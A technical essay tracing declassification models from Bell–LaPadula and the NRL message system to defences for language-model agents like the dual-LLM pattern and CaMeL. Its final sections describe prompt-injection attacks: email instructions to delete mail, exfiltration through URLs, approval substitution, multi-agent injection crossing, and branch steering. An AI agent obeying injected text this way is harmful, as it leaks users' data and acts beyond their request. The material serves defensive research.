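After Bell and LaPadula, some designers narrowed the exemption by limiting what a releasing program can read and write, whose information it can release, or who can influence the program. Others rewrote the policy so that a permitted release no longer breaks a rule. Both approaches require less trust than letting a program write anywhere, but they still depend on some program or person to choose what to release.

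### Release as a rule of the application

SIGMA, the message system tested in Hawaii, needed a trusted process to copy an unclassified paragraph out of a Secret message. The Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) drew on that experience to design a family of message systems with rules about message users' work. Landwehr, Heitmeyer and McLean published the security model in 1984. In 2001, they described it as the first model in an archival journal to start from an application's requirements instead of an operating system's structure.

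The model has ten rules, two of which govern release:

- Only a user in the role of *downgrader* may lower a classification, and only by invoking a downgrade operation.
- Only a user in the role of *releaser* may release a draft message, and the system must record that user's identity in the message.

A downgrade that meets these conditions is an ordinary permitted action. Wyatt (1984), in *Multilevel Security for the Integrated Software System Mail Application*, used the same ten headings to check his design for secure electronic mail, some months before the model appeared in the journal.

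Heitmeyer and Cornwell (1985), in *Specifications for Three Members of the Military Message System (MMS) Family*, show how the rules work in practice. Each user has a clearance, a set of authorised roles and a set of current roles. An officer can therefore drop the downgrader role while reading her mail and resume it for a particular release.

The model also distinguishes *objects*, which have a single classification, from *containers*, which have their own classification but may hold items with lower ones. A Secret message can contain an Unclassified paragraph. When the officer copies that paragraph into a text file, the copy keeps its Unclassified label. She does not need a special role or a trusted process because nothing has been downgraded.

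A paragraph that is harmless alone may be revealing in context. The designers therefore let a container be marked "Container Clearance Required", which means a user must be cleared for the whole container to view anything inside it. In M2, the fullest of the three systems that Heitmeyer and Cornwell specify, all messages carry this mark. Someone with no clearance cannot view the Unclassified paragraph inside the Secret message, but he can read a copy the officer has taken out. Under the model's assumptions, she uses good judgement when she takes it out.

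A site can also choose to install a system with more or less power to release information. The smallest system, M0, only displays and files incoming messages and has no command to reclassify anything. M1 adds commands to write and send messages and to reclassify message files. M2 can also reclassify text files and terminals, but not draft messages. In all three, any command that displays an item's value must also display its classification, so the officer sees the label of whatever she is about to release.

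These rules remove the exception from the policy by trusting more of the application. The star-property confined the officer's editor even if an enemy wrote it. In the message system, an editor that handles a Secret paragraph and an Unclassified one at the same time could copy Secret text into the Unclassified paragraph, where it would carry an Unclassified label. A Trojan horse in the command software could also issue a downgrade while the officer holds the role. The designers must establish that the software carries out its users' commands and only those commands.

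The model also relies on users to enter the correct classification and on the security officer to give roles to suitable people. These assumptions are no weaker than those an office makes about paper documents, and they are at least written down where users can read them.

In *Multilevel Object Security Model*, Sullivan, Lunt and Proctor (1986) tried to design a model that would meet the requirements of both Bell–LaPadula and the NRL model, with the ease of verification of the first and the flexibility for users of the second. NRL built prototypes of its message systems, but nobody built a trustworthy implementation, so it remains unclear how well the rules would have worked in daily use. In 2001 Landwehr and colleagues still considered their way of writing informal security models relevant, and noted that their paper on the NRL model had introduced access controls based on user roles.

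### The separation kernel

Rushby thought the trouble with trusted processes came from using one kernel to enforce one policy on every program. His best example was the ACCAT Guard, whose designers needed trusted processes to bypass the KSOS kernel's ban on downward flow. According to a report he quotes, verifying those processes took "far more resources than originally planned".

He proposed that designers start by imagining a separate computer for every component, with wires only where two components need to communicate. In a system that shares files between users at different levels, each user would have a private machine with a single line to a file server, and only the file server would have to enforce the level rules. A printer server would have different duties, such as putting the right classification on each header page and never printing part of one job inside another.

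The printer server would still need files of every level deleted after printing. The file server provides one extra service for this, deleting a spool file, so the printer server needs no exemption from the star-property. The designer can work out exactly what that service could reveal. The file server must provide this service only to the printer server.

Rushby's fullest example is an encryption device that sits between a computer and a network. It has four components:

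- The *red* component receives readable data from the computer.
- The *crypto* encrypts that data.
- The *black* component sends the encrypted data over the network.
- The *censor* sits on a second line from red to black, called the bypass, which carries the packet headers that black needs in readable form.

User data must never reach the network unencrypted, but the red software is too large and complex to verify. A hostile red component might disguise user data as headers and send it through the bypass. The censor therefore checks that everything on the bypass looks like a legitimate exchange of headers. Rushby thought a fairly simple censor could reduce the illicit flow to an acceptable level, though not to zero. Apart from the crypto, a physical device that the designers trust, the censor is the only component whose behaviour needs verification, as long as the four components are otherwise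 isolated.

Separate computers were expensive in 1981, so Rushby introduced the *separation kernel*, which makes one computer behave like several isolated machines joined by fixed lines. The kernel does not compare security levels, and the line through the censor is part of its configuration, so the censor can pass data from the readable side to the network side without special privilege.

Such a kernel can be very small. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in England built one for the PDP-11/34 that took up about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. Each component had a fixed area of memory and ran until it voluntarily gave up the processor. The designers banned devices with direct access to memory so that the kernel didn't have to manage them.

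#### Proving that there are no other channels

To verify a separation kernel, one must show that its components can communicate only through the permitted channels. Rushby's method is to cut those channels and prove that nothing else connects the components. Suppose two components, red and black, communicate through a shared variable X. The verifier replaces X with X₁ wherever red uses it and with X₂ wherever black uses it. If red and black are now isolated, X was the only channel between them.

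The proof of isolation uses two functions, REDABS and BLACKABS, which extract from the state of the real machine what red and black would each see on a machine of their own. If the real machine carries out an operation for red and moves from state S to state T, two equations must hold:

REDABS(T) = REDOP(REDABS(S))

BLACKABS(T) = BLACKABS(S)

REDOP is the operation as it would run on red's private machine. The first equation means red gets the same result as it would on that machine, and the second means the operation changes nothing visible to black. Four other conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation.

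This method can handle steps that a comparison of labels would reject. When the processor switches from red to black, the kernel must save red's registers and load black's. That step touches both components' data, so a tool that checks only labels reports a violation, although no information passes between the components. The step satisfies the equations because each component has access only to its own registers.

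The kernel's proof does not cover the components. It would still hold if the censor let everything through, because the line through the censor is one of the lines the verifier cut. Rushby also conceded that specifying each component so that together they enforce the overall policy is a formidable task. He replied to sceptics that the same interactions exist in a conventional system, where they are harder to see.

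Rushby recommended the approach mainly for small systems with a single purpose. A general-purpose system has no fixed list of components to connect, because users keep adding programs. Rushby's 1984 paper, *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, developed the approach into three layers, with the separation mechanism at the bottom.

### Type enforcement and assured pipelines

A conventional kernel can also give a downgrader a narrow channel by restricting which kinds of file the downgrader may access. Earl Boebert and Richard Kain proposed such a mechanism, called *type enforcement*, in 1985 for the Secure Ada Target, a Honeywell design that later became LOCK. The kernel gives every subject a *domain* and every object a *type*, and a table lists what each domain may do with each type. SELinux later adopted type enforcement as its main form of control.

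One of Boebert and Kain's examples was printing classified documents, where a program must put the correct label on every page before the text goes to the printer. They let only the labelling program write files of the type "labelled text", and let the printer's program read only that type, so any text must go through the labeller before it is printed. They called this arrangement an *assured pipeline*.

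The same idea can confine a downgrader. Suppose a site wants to publish extracts from Secret plans after a security officer has reviewed them:

| Domain | Plan (Secret) | Approved extract (Secret) | Outgoing text (Unclassified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | Read, write | None | None |
| Review program | Read | Write | None |
| Downgrader | None | Read | Write |
| Network sender | None | None | Read |

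The sender can read only outgoing text, which only the downgrader can write. The downgrader can read only approved extracts, which only the review program can write. If the kernel enforces the table, text from a plan must pass through the review program and then the downgrader to reach the network.

The downgrader still writes from Secret to Unclassified, so a kernel that also enforces the star-property must exempt it. But an attacker now gains much less from the exemption. Ordinary programs cannot change the type table, whereas in Bell's version some could change the access matrix. In this example, a hostile downgrader could publish an extract twice, garble it or send it at the wrong time, but it could not open a plan.

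Most of the risk has moved to the review program. It reads the plans and writes the approved extracts, so if it contains a Trojan horse, it can label an entire plan "approved", and the downgrader will publish it. The review program reads and writes only at Secret, so it obeys the star-property and does not appear on a list of trusted subjects, and an evaluator who looked only at the exemptions would miss it.

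The site must also trust whoever maintains the table and decides which programs may run in which domain. One careless entry that let the editor write approved extracts would create a path that bypasses the officer. An evaluator can search a small table for such paths by hand, but a modern SELinux policy has many thousands of rules, so searching it requires software.

### Noninterference

Type enforcement controls access to files, but a program can also leak information through an error code or the state of a shared resource. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined security by what users can observe, which in principle covers all such paths. NCSC classes their *noninterference* as an external-interface model, one that does not constrain the system's internal structure. Rushby notes that the SRI group had already defined security by inputs and outputs.

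To state the definition, let α be a sequence of actions, let run(α) be the state of the system after those actions, and let out(s, a) be what a user sees when she performs action a in state s. Every action belongs to a domain, which here means a user or group of users. For a domain u, purge(α, u) is the sequence that remains after deleting every action by a domain that may not influence u. The system satisfies noninterference if

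out(run(α), a) = out(run(purge(α, u)), a)

for every sequence α, every domain u and every action a that belongs to u.

Suppose a Secret user performs h₁, an Unclassified user performs l₁, and then the Secret user performs h₂. The purge for the Unclassified user leaves only l₁. The answer to any query he makes next must be the same as if the Secret user had never used the machine. Because the equation concerns outputs instead of labels, it avoids McLean's objection to judging security by single states.

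#### A policy with a downgrader

The definition works well for a system that never releases anything. A system that does release information might have three domains: H, which has secrets; D, a downgrader; and L, the public side. H may influence D, and D may influence L, but H may not influence L directly. Each domain may also influence itself. This policy is *intransitive*, because permission from H to D and from D to L does not imply permission from H to L.

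Let h be an action by H and d an action by the downgrader, D. If h comes before d, the ordinary purge for L deletes h and leaves d. L must therefore see the same thing whether or not H acted, so D may never release anything it has learned from H. Allowing H to influence L directly would permit the release, but it would also let H bypass D.

Thomas Haigh and William Young found a solution in 1987, while extending noninterference to cover the Secure Ada Target. Their purge keeps an action by H if D acts afterwards and could have passed on the action's effects. The purge for L works backwards from the end of the sequence, tracking the set of domains that can still affect L. This set initially contains only L. If an action's domain may influence any member of the set, the purge keeps the action and adds its domain to the set. Otherwise, it deletes the action.

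For the sequence "h, d":

1. The last action is d. D may influence L, so d stays and the set becomes {L, D}.
2. The earlier action is h. H may influence D, which is in the set, so h stays.
3. The purged sequence is "h, d", the same as the original.

For the sequence "d, h":

1. The last action is h. The set contains only L, which H may not influence, so h goes.
2. The earlier action is d. D may influence L, so d stays.
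3. The purged sequence is "d".

A system satisfies *intransitive noninterference* if the earlier equation holds with this new purge. L may learn about what H did before D acted, but not about anything H has done since.

A small system shows the difference. D has an in-tray and L has a public notice, each holding one digit that starts at 0. The action h puts a 1 in the tray, and d copies the tray to the notice. After "h, d" the notice shows 1, which the definition permits because the purge deletes nothing. After "d, h" the notice shows 0, as it does after "d" alone, so the equation holds too.

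Suppose a fault in the kernel makes h write a 1 directly to the notice. The notice then shows 1 after "d, h" but 0 after "d" alone, so the equation fails and the proof attempt reveals the bypass.

#### What D may release

Intransitive noninterference allows only D to release information, but it doesn't limit what D releases. If the tray held the entire Secret plan instead of a digit, and d copied all of it to the notice, the system would still satisfy the definition. Purging "h, d" leaves the sequence unchanged, so both sides of the equation are the output of the same run, and they are equal whatever D writes.

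Even the claim that releases go through D needs care, because the definition requires only that D act after H. A kernel could store H's text in a hidden buffer and copy it to the notice whenever D does anything, such as asking for the time. The purge would keep both actions and the equation would hold, although D's program never saw the text. Ron van der Meyden examined weaknesses of this kind in 2007 and proposed stronger definitions. Under one, D can pass on only what it has observed.

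Designers cannot check the equation directly, because there are infinitely many sequences of actions. Instead, they use an *unwinding theorem*, which reduces the equation to conditions on single steps, much as the Basic Security Theorem does for secure states. In 1992 Rushby accepted Haigh and Young's definition for intransitive policies but argued that their unwinding theorem was incorrect. He supplied a different one with a machine-checked proof. He also showed that intransitive noninterference reduces to ordinary noninterference when the policy is transitive, so designers can use one theory for both kinds of policy.

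Researchers have since applied the theory to working code. Rushby reports that the KSOS developers had provided only "illustrative" proofs of the implementation. In 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues proved a variant of intransitive noninterference for the 8,830 lines of C in seL4, a small general-purpose kernel that can serve as a separation kernel. They assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct, and their proof does not cover timing channels. A site that runs a guard on seL4 can have far better evidence that nothing bypasses the guard than the ACCAT designers had. As in 1981, the site still needs separate evidence that the guard's own decisions are correct.

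### Declassification inside a program

A kernel treats a whole process as one unit, but a compiler can follow individual variables. It has to consider more than direct copying. NCSC gives an example from Dorothy Denning's work in the 1970s:

if a = 0 then b := c

When a is 0, information flows explicitly from c to b. It also flows *implicitly* from a to b, because a reader who sees whether b has changed may learn whether a was 0. If a is Secret and b is Unclassified, the compiler must reject this line even if c is a harmless constant.

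A compiler that strictly prevented secret data from affecting public output would, like the star-property, block legitimate programs. A login program could not tell a user that her password was wrong, because the answer depends on the secret password. Languages with information-flow control therefore include a *declassify* operation, which releases the value of one expression at one point in the program. The rest of the program stays under the ordinary rules, and a reviewer can search the code for every place where a release can happen.

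#### Owners and labels

Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov asked who should have the right to declassify. In their 1997 *decentralised label model*, each owner of a piece of data has a policy listing the readers that owner allows. A person may read the data only if every owner's policy permits it. A program can relax a policy only if it runs with the authority of the policy's owner.

They illustrate it with tax preparation. Bob gives his financial figures to a program that belongs to a tax preparer, and the program combines them with the preparer's confidential database. Bob's figures have the label {Bob: Bob}, which means that Bob owns them and allows only himself to read them. The database has the label {Preparer: Preparer}. The finished tax return depends on both, so its label is

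{Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}.

At this point nobody may read the return, since no reader appears in both policies. The preparer's program has the preparer's authority, so it can remove the preparer's policy after checking that the return reveals nothing valuable about the database. That leaves only Bob's policy, {Bob: Bob}, so Bob can read his return. The program cannot remove Bob's policy, so the preparer cannot read the return.

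A trusted subject in the Bell–LaPadula model is exempt from the star-property for everyone's data, whereas in the decentralised model an error in the preparer's code can leak the preparer's secrets but not Bob's. Bob must still trust the compiler, the system that runs the program and any code he gives his authority to. The decentralised model does not limit what an owner's code may release on that owner's behalf.

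HiStar, an operating system that Nickolai Zeldovich and colleagues presented in 2006, applied similar ideas to whole processes. Any process can create a category of secret, which it then owns. Other processes may read data in that category only if they accept a restriction on where they can send information afterwards, and only an owner can lift that restriction. Flume, which Maxwell Krohn and colleagues presented in 2007, brought this kind of control to Linux. Designers of language-model agents have recently adopted label tracking too.

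A virus scanner shows the benefit. It is a large program that must read all of a user's files and needs frequent updates from outside. On HiStar, the scanner runs under the restriction for that user's category, so it cannot send anything to the network. A wrapper program of about 110 lines owns the category and reports the scanner's findings to the user. A reviewer who could not keep up with changes to the scanner can read the wrapper in an afternoon.

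Even though the wrapper is small, its output could leak data if published. If it sent an outside server a "clean" or "infected" verdict on each of 1,000 files, a hostile scanner could encode 1,000 bits of the user's data in those verdicts. The wrapper avoids this leak as long as it reports only to the user, who is already entitled to the data.

#### Robust declassification

An owner may approve a declassification without realising that an attacker can choose what it releases, as happened with the trusted copier in Taylor's attack. Steve Zdancewic and Myers addressed this danger in 2001 with *robust declassification*, which requires that an attacker who can interfere with a system learn no more than one who only watches it.

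Consider a program with two Secret variables, s₁ and s₂, and an attacker who controls the variable *choice*:

if choice = 1 then out := declassify(s₁) else out := declassify(s₂)

Suppose two runs have the same s₁ but different s₂. If the attacker sets *choice* to 1, he sees the same output in both and learns nothing about s₂. If he sets it to 2, the outputs differ. His input has changed which secret he can learn about, so the program is not robust.

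Myers, Andrei Sabelfeld and Zdancewic later showed how a compiler can enforce robustness. It tracks integrity as well as secrecy, and rejects a declassification if low-integrity data could affect either the decision to release or the value released. This rule is often too strict, since a useful program may have to respond to requests from outsiders. The programmer can use *endorsement* to mark a low-integrity value as reliable, ideally after checking it. An endorsement is itself an exception to the integrity rules, and a careless one may again let attackers influence what is released.

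Robustness addresses the assumption that no untrusted program can steer a trusted one into a wrong release. Neither the Basic Security Theorem nor intransitive noninterference covers this assumption. But a program can be perfectly robust and still publish the entire plan every time, if it takes no input from an attacker.

#### What, who, where and when

By 2005 there were so many definitions of safe declassification that Sabelfeld and David Sands sorted them by the aspect of release they control:

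| Dimension | Question | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| What | Which information may go out? | The average salary, but no individual salary |
| Who | Who controls the release? | Only code with Bob's authority may release Bob's figures |
| Where | At which point in the system or program? | Only through the downgrader D |
| When | At what time or after which event? | The software key, after the customer has paid |

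Intransitive noninterference belongs under "where", while the decentralised label model and robust declassification belong under "who". A system can be strict in one dimension and lax in the others. The Bell–LaPadula exemption is a coarse rule about "who": it specifies which subjects may release information but does not address the other three dimensions.

Sabelfeld and Sands also proposed principles that a sensible definition should meet. One is that adding a declassification to a secure program should never make it insecure. The Basic Security Theorem has the same feature and drawback, since a designer can pass either test by declaring more exceptions. Another is that a declassification must not hide other leaks, which rules out definitions under which checking stops after a program's first permitted release.

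Rules about "what" may be released come closest to answering the question that the other designs leave to trusted code. In 2003 Sabelfeld and Myers proposed one, *delimited release*, which lets a program reveal only the initial values of the expressions it declares. If a program declares the average of three salaries (30,000, 50,000 and 70,000), it may publish 50,000. A dishonest programmer could overwrite the second and third salaries with the first, so that declassifying the "average" would reveal the first person's salary, 30,000. Delimited release rejects this program because the published number is not the average of the original values.

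The dimensions also have to work together. A rule might let a program reveal whether a guess at a four-digit PIN is correct. Each wrong guess eliminates only one of 10,000 possibilities, but an attacker who may guess 10,000 times is sure to find the PIN. A limit of three guesses, which is a rule about "when", reduces the attacker's chance to 3 in 10,000.

Averages and PIN checks suit this approach because a programmer can specify exactly what information may be released. A security officer who sanitises an intelligence report relies on judgement instead of a formula. A compiler can confirm that only the text she approved leaves the program, but it cannot check whether she was right to approve it.

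## Is a language-model planner a trusted subject?

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes text in reply. An *agent* is a system in which such a model acts for a user through *tools*, which are functions that search a mailbox, fetch a web page or send a message. The model uses a tool by writing a *tool call* that names the tool and its arguments. Ordinary software, often called the harness, runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The *planner* is the model that chooses which tools to call, in what order and with what arguments. *Prompt injection* is text placed in data that a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Simon Willison's 2023 essay *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* gives the example of a stranger's email that contains an instruction for an assistant called Marvin to delete all the user's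 emails. The user only asked Marvin for a summary, but the model receives her request and the email in the same stream of text and may follow either.

The planner in most agents acts as a trusted subject, but nobody has produced the evidence that Bell required for an exemption. The comparison is imperfect, and most of the differences make the planner harder to trust than a guard.

### An agent in Bell–LaPadula terms

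Suppose a company's assistant *a* may read an employee's mailbox, fetch web pages and send messages to any address. Let the mailbox have the level Private and everything outside the company the level Public, with Public below Private. The assistant's open accesses might include

(a, mailbox, read) and (a, outgoing message, append).

If *a* ran at Private and belonged to S′, the set of subjects that must obey the star-property, the second access would be illegal. An ordinary harness does not compare levels, so it allows both accesses, as a Bell–LaPadula system would for a trusted subject. The Multics designers reviewed their service programs one by one before exempting any, but the builder of an ordinary agent never decides whether to exempt it, because there is no flow rule.

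Strictly speaking, the subject is the process that runs the agent. The planner only writes text, and the harness opens the mailbox and sends the message. But the harness carries out the instructions in that text, so the process is only as reliable as the planner.

A component is trusted if the policy fails when the component misbehaves, and an ordinary planner is trusted in this sense. One of Willison's examples is an instruction to search the mailbox for "password reset" and post the results to an attacker's server. If the planner writes those two calls, no other part of the system blocks them.

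The planner reads high and writes low even in an agent that cannot send messages. Fetching a web page sends its address to an outside server, and the address can contain data. The 256-bit key from the guard example would fit in 43 characters of the address. Willison points out that displaying an image can leak data in the same way, because the user's device requests the image from whatever address the model wrote.

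Some harnesses ask the user to approve risky calls, which gives her the role of the ACCAT Guard's Security Watch Officer. Willison expected this to work badly, because people use an assistant to avoid tedious work and would soon click "OK" as fast as possible. Approval can also fail when the user pays attention. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that needs approval before each message, but the approval applies to whatever message it sends next. The user approves a harmless reply, and before the agent sends it, an injected instruction causes the model to send private data under that approval instead. The ACCAT Guard had to prevent the same substitution between the officer's screen and the outgoing line.

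Where Bell asked for a demonstration of good behaviour, the evidence for a planner consists mainly of tests.

### Where the comparison fails

Prompt injection is first a failure of integrity. The stranger's email is low-integrity data, and Bell–LaPadula lets a high-level subject read it. If Marvin obeys the email and deletes the mailbox, no secret gets out. A secret leaks only if Marvin is also steered into sending private data to someone, and even a perfect secrecy rule would stop only that. The simple integrity property planned for KSOS would forbid Marvin from relying on the email at all. An ordinary agent is therefore exempt from both rules, and an outsider can exploit the missing secrecy rule because the integrity rule is missing too.

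A guard also ran fixed code. The content of a message could determine whether the guard accepted or rejected it, but unless the code had a bug, no message could make the guard do anything else. A model's parameters may be fixed too, but any sentence it reads can act like a program instruction. In this respect, the planner is closer to the officer's word processor opening a booby-trapped document. Nobody needed to trust the word processor, because the star-property confined it.

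The third difference is that a planner has no specification. The Message Flow Modulator's specification determined every character of its output. A planner has to do what the user meant, and nobody can write that down as a function of the text it receives. Without a specification, there is nothing to prove about the planner's code, even if the proof tools could handle a neural network.

Noninterference, a general security definition, is too strict for some useful agents. Dongol considers a calendar assistant that tells anyone who asks for a meeting when its user is free. This assistant violates noninterference because outsiders learn something private, even though the user wants them to. Dongol's alternative, *relative security*, compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it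 leaks nothing that the reference agent wouldn't also leak. It can obey an injected "send your calendar" and still be secure, because an honest meeting request would have revealed the same thing, but it can't obey an injected "also include the reset code", because no email could make the reference agent reveal the code. Researchers can prove this property for the whole agent, but only if a plan already exists. Dongol leaves out agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along, including the ordinary agent described above.

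### The dual-model pattern

If a planner cannot be shown to resist hostile text, a designer can try to keep such text away from it. Willison proposed this in 2023, using two models and a piece of ordinary software called the controller. The *privileged* model takes the user's request and may call tools. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A request to summarise the latest email goes like this:

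1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email but shows the privileged model only the variable's name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

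An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary but cannot reach the model that has the tools. As one exception, Willison allowed the controller to pass on an answer from the quarantined model if the controller can check that the answer is one of a fixed set of categories.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. Users can also paste hostile text into their own requests.

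Two years later, Google DeepMind's paper on CaMeL pointed out another flaw in the pattern. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans to look up the address and send the document there. But the quarantined model finds the address, so anyone who can write in the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the attacker, even though every step of the plan is what the user wanted.

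### One task in CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is the system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in that paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It keeps the two models and adds a program, labels and a policy check. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting:

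1. The planner reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the text came from an untrusted source.
3. The quarantined model receives the email and must return something in the form of an email address.
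4. The interpreter stores the address and records that it derives from the email, so it is untrusted too.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy, which allows the call only if the recipient is trusted. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user.

The planner never sees the email, so an instruction in it to delete the mailbox can't affect the program. If the email gives a false address for Bob, the quarantined model may return that address, but the policy check can stop the message or refer it to the user.

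CaMeL's labels, called *capabilities*, record where a value came from and who may read it, so they cover both integrity and secrecy. The policy check serves as the reference monitor that the ordinary agent lacked.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) separates two guarantees. The first, *control-flow integrity*, means that the agent can only follow paths in a plan made from trusted information. Untrusted data may decide which existing branch the program takes, but cannot add a new one. CaMeL provides this guarantee without any policies. The second covers the data passed to each call and depends on written policies, so with no policies the false address would go through.

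### What CaMeL still trusts

The design implies the following list of trusted parts:

| Part | What has to be true of it |
|---|---|
| User's request | It contains no text from an attacker |
| Planner | Its program does what the user asked |
| Tool descriptions | They are accurate, and no attacker wrote them |
| Interpreter | It follows the program and labels every value correctly |
| Labels and policies | They match what the user wants to release, and to whom |
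| User | She reads each approval request before she accepts it |

The quarantined model is not on the list because the design assumes an attacker may control its answers. But if no policy covers an answer, the user depends on that model too.

The planner is still in the trusted base, but CaMeL makes its job much easier. It has to write a suitable program for an honest request, rather than resist every text an attacker might write, as it would in an ordinary agent. Several studies from 2026 examine whether the other parts in the table can be relied on to keep the job this easy.

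#### The request

The assumption that the request contains only the user's words can fail in long conversations. When a conversation grows too long for the model, many harnesses replace its earlier turns with a model-written summary. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents. Every summary appeared in the conversation as a message from the user.

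They then tested Progent, which derives a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request. In one scenario, the user had stated whom to pay, a planted notice gave a different account as plain data, and the user later asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent worked from a summary, its policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with another. The policy never allowed that payment when Progent worked from the user's own words. They did not test CaMeL, but a CaMeL planner that treated such a summary as the user's request would read an attacker's text as trusted input. Fei and colleagues propose that the system authenticate each user message on arrival and give the component that sets permissions only those exact messages.

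#### The interpreter

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking of labels. The first is a version of a puzzle that researchers have known since the 1970s. A program could reveal whether a secret bank balance is above some threshold as follows:

1. It sets two public variables, *tmp* and *rich*, to true.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, it sets *tmp* to false.
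3. If *tmp* is still true, it sets *rich* to false.
4. If *rich* is true, it sends an email to an outsider.

With a high balance, the program changes *tmp* in the second step, and the interpreter labels *tmp* secret. The program then skips the third step, so *rich* stays true and keeps its public label. Because the condition in the fourth step is public, the interpreter allows the email. With a low balance, *rich* becomes false and the program sends nothing, so the outsider can tell whether the balance is high by whether an email arrives. The interpreter doesn't prevent this leak because it labels a variable only when the program assigns to it, and a high balance makes the program skip the assignment to *rich*.

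The second leak is outside the interpreter. When a run fails, an ordinary Python loop tries again, and nothing tracks the information that reaches the loop. Whether the policy blocked a run can depend on one bit of a secret, so each run can leak one bit. The loop can repeat this, and a 256-bit key would take 256 runs to leak.

An attacker who cannot reach the planner cannot simply tell it to write a program like the one with *tmp* and *rich*. The gap still matters, because labels should also catch a bad program that the planner writes by mistake. Garby and colleagues note that no theorem shows CaMeL's tracking to be sound. They built a small programming language for agents and proved a probabilistic form of noninterference for every program in it. The proof assistant Lean checked the proofs, and the verified interpreter itself calls the model. Good's group had taken a similar approach when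 it proved code for the Message Flow Modulator. In both systems, the part around the judgement has a specification even if the judgement does not.

#### Several agents together

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one protected agent passes a task to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which an orchestrator passes tasks to a database agent and a notification agent. They asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

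The planted text never reached the planners of the orchestrator or the database agent. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request. The notification agent's planner therefore treated the planted instruction as trusted text and added the email to its program. Each agent followed its own rules, but those rules left a gap similar to the one that Taylor's attack on the trusted copier depended on.

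The remedy, *multi-CaMeL*, gives each agent two channels to the next. One carries instructions, which must not depend on any tool's output, and the other carries data that the receiving planner cannot see. The interpreter enforces this separation. Multi-CaMeL extends the original interpreter, so it has the same label gap with skipped assignments, but it does not retry failed runs.

#### Data that chooses the branch

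*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner has to write its whole program before the agent looks at the screen, so the program must allow for many situations. The average program had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL programs on a benchmark of ordinary tool calls.

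Each extra branch gives an attacker another path to target. Foerster and colleagues describe *branch steering*, in which an attacker misleads the model that reads the screen so that the program takes the branch the attacker wants. For example, a plan may reasonably tell the agent to dismiss a cookie notice if one appears. If an advertisement is made to look like a cookie notice, the agent clicks it and is taken to a malicious site. Control-flow integrity still holds, because the click was in the plan. Policies help less here than with email, because "click at this point on the screen" lacks the kind of meaning that lets a rule refer to "send this to that address".

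*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) leaves open how a planner that cannot see the screen should recover from unexpected states without weakening the trust boundary.

### How well does CaMeL do on AgentDojo?

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark that researchers most often use to compare these defences. It launched with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, a bank, Slack and a travel service. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's text is placed where untrusted data would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, fixed functions then check whether the money moved or the email went out in the simulated world, so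 no model has to judge the result.

The version that Peters-Gill and colleagues used has 35 attacker goals. Pairing each with every user task in its setting gives

40 × 14 + 16 × 9 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 = 949 cases.

They divided each setting's tools among several agents and ran all 949 cases with five models. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
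|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

When each agent used CaMeL, every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another in the way described above. The experiments used no security policies, so they provide evidence about control flow but little about how well CaMeL protects against a false address.

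The protection makes agents complete fewer tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected in a file can call another tool, but a CaMeL agent can only take steps already in its program.

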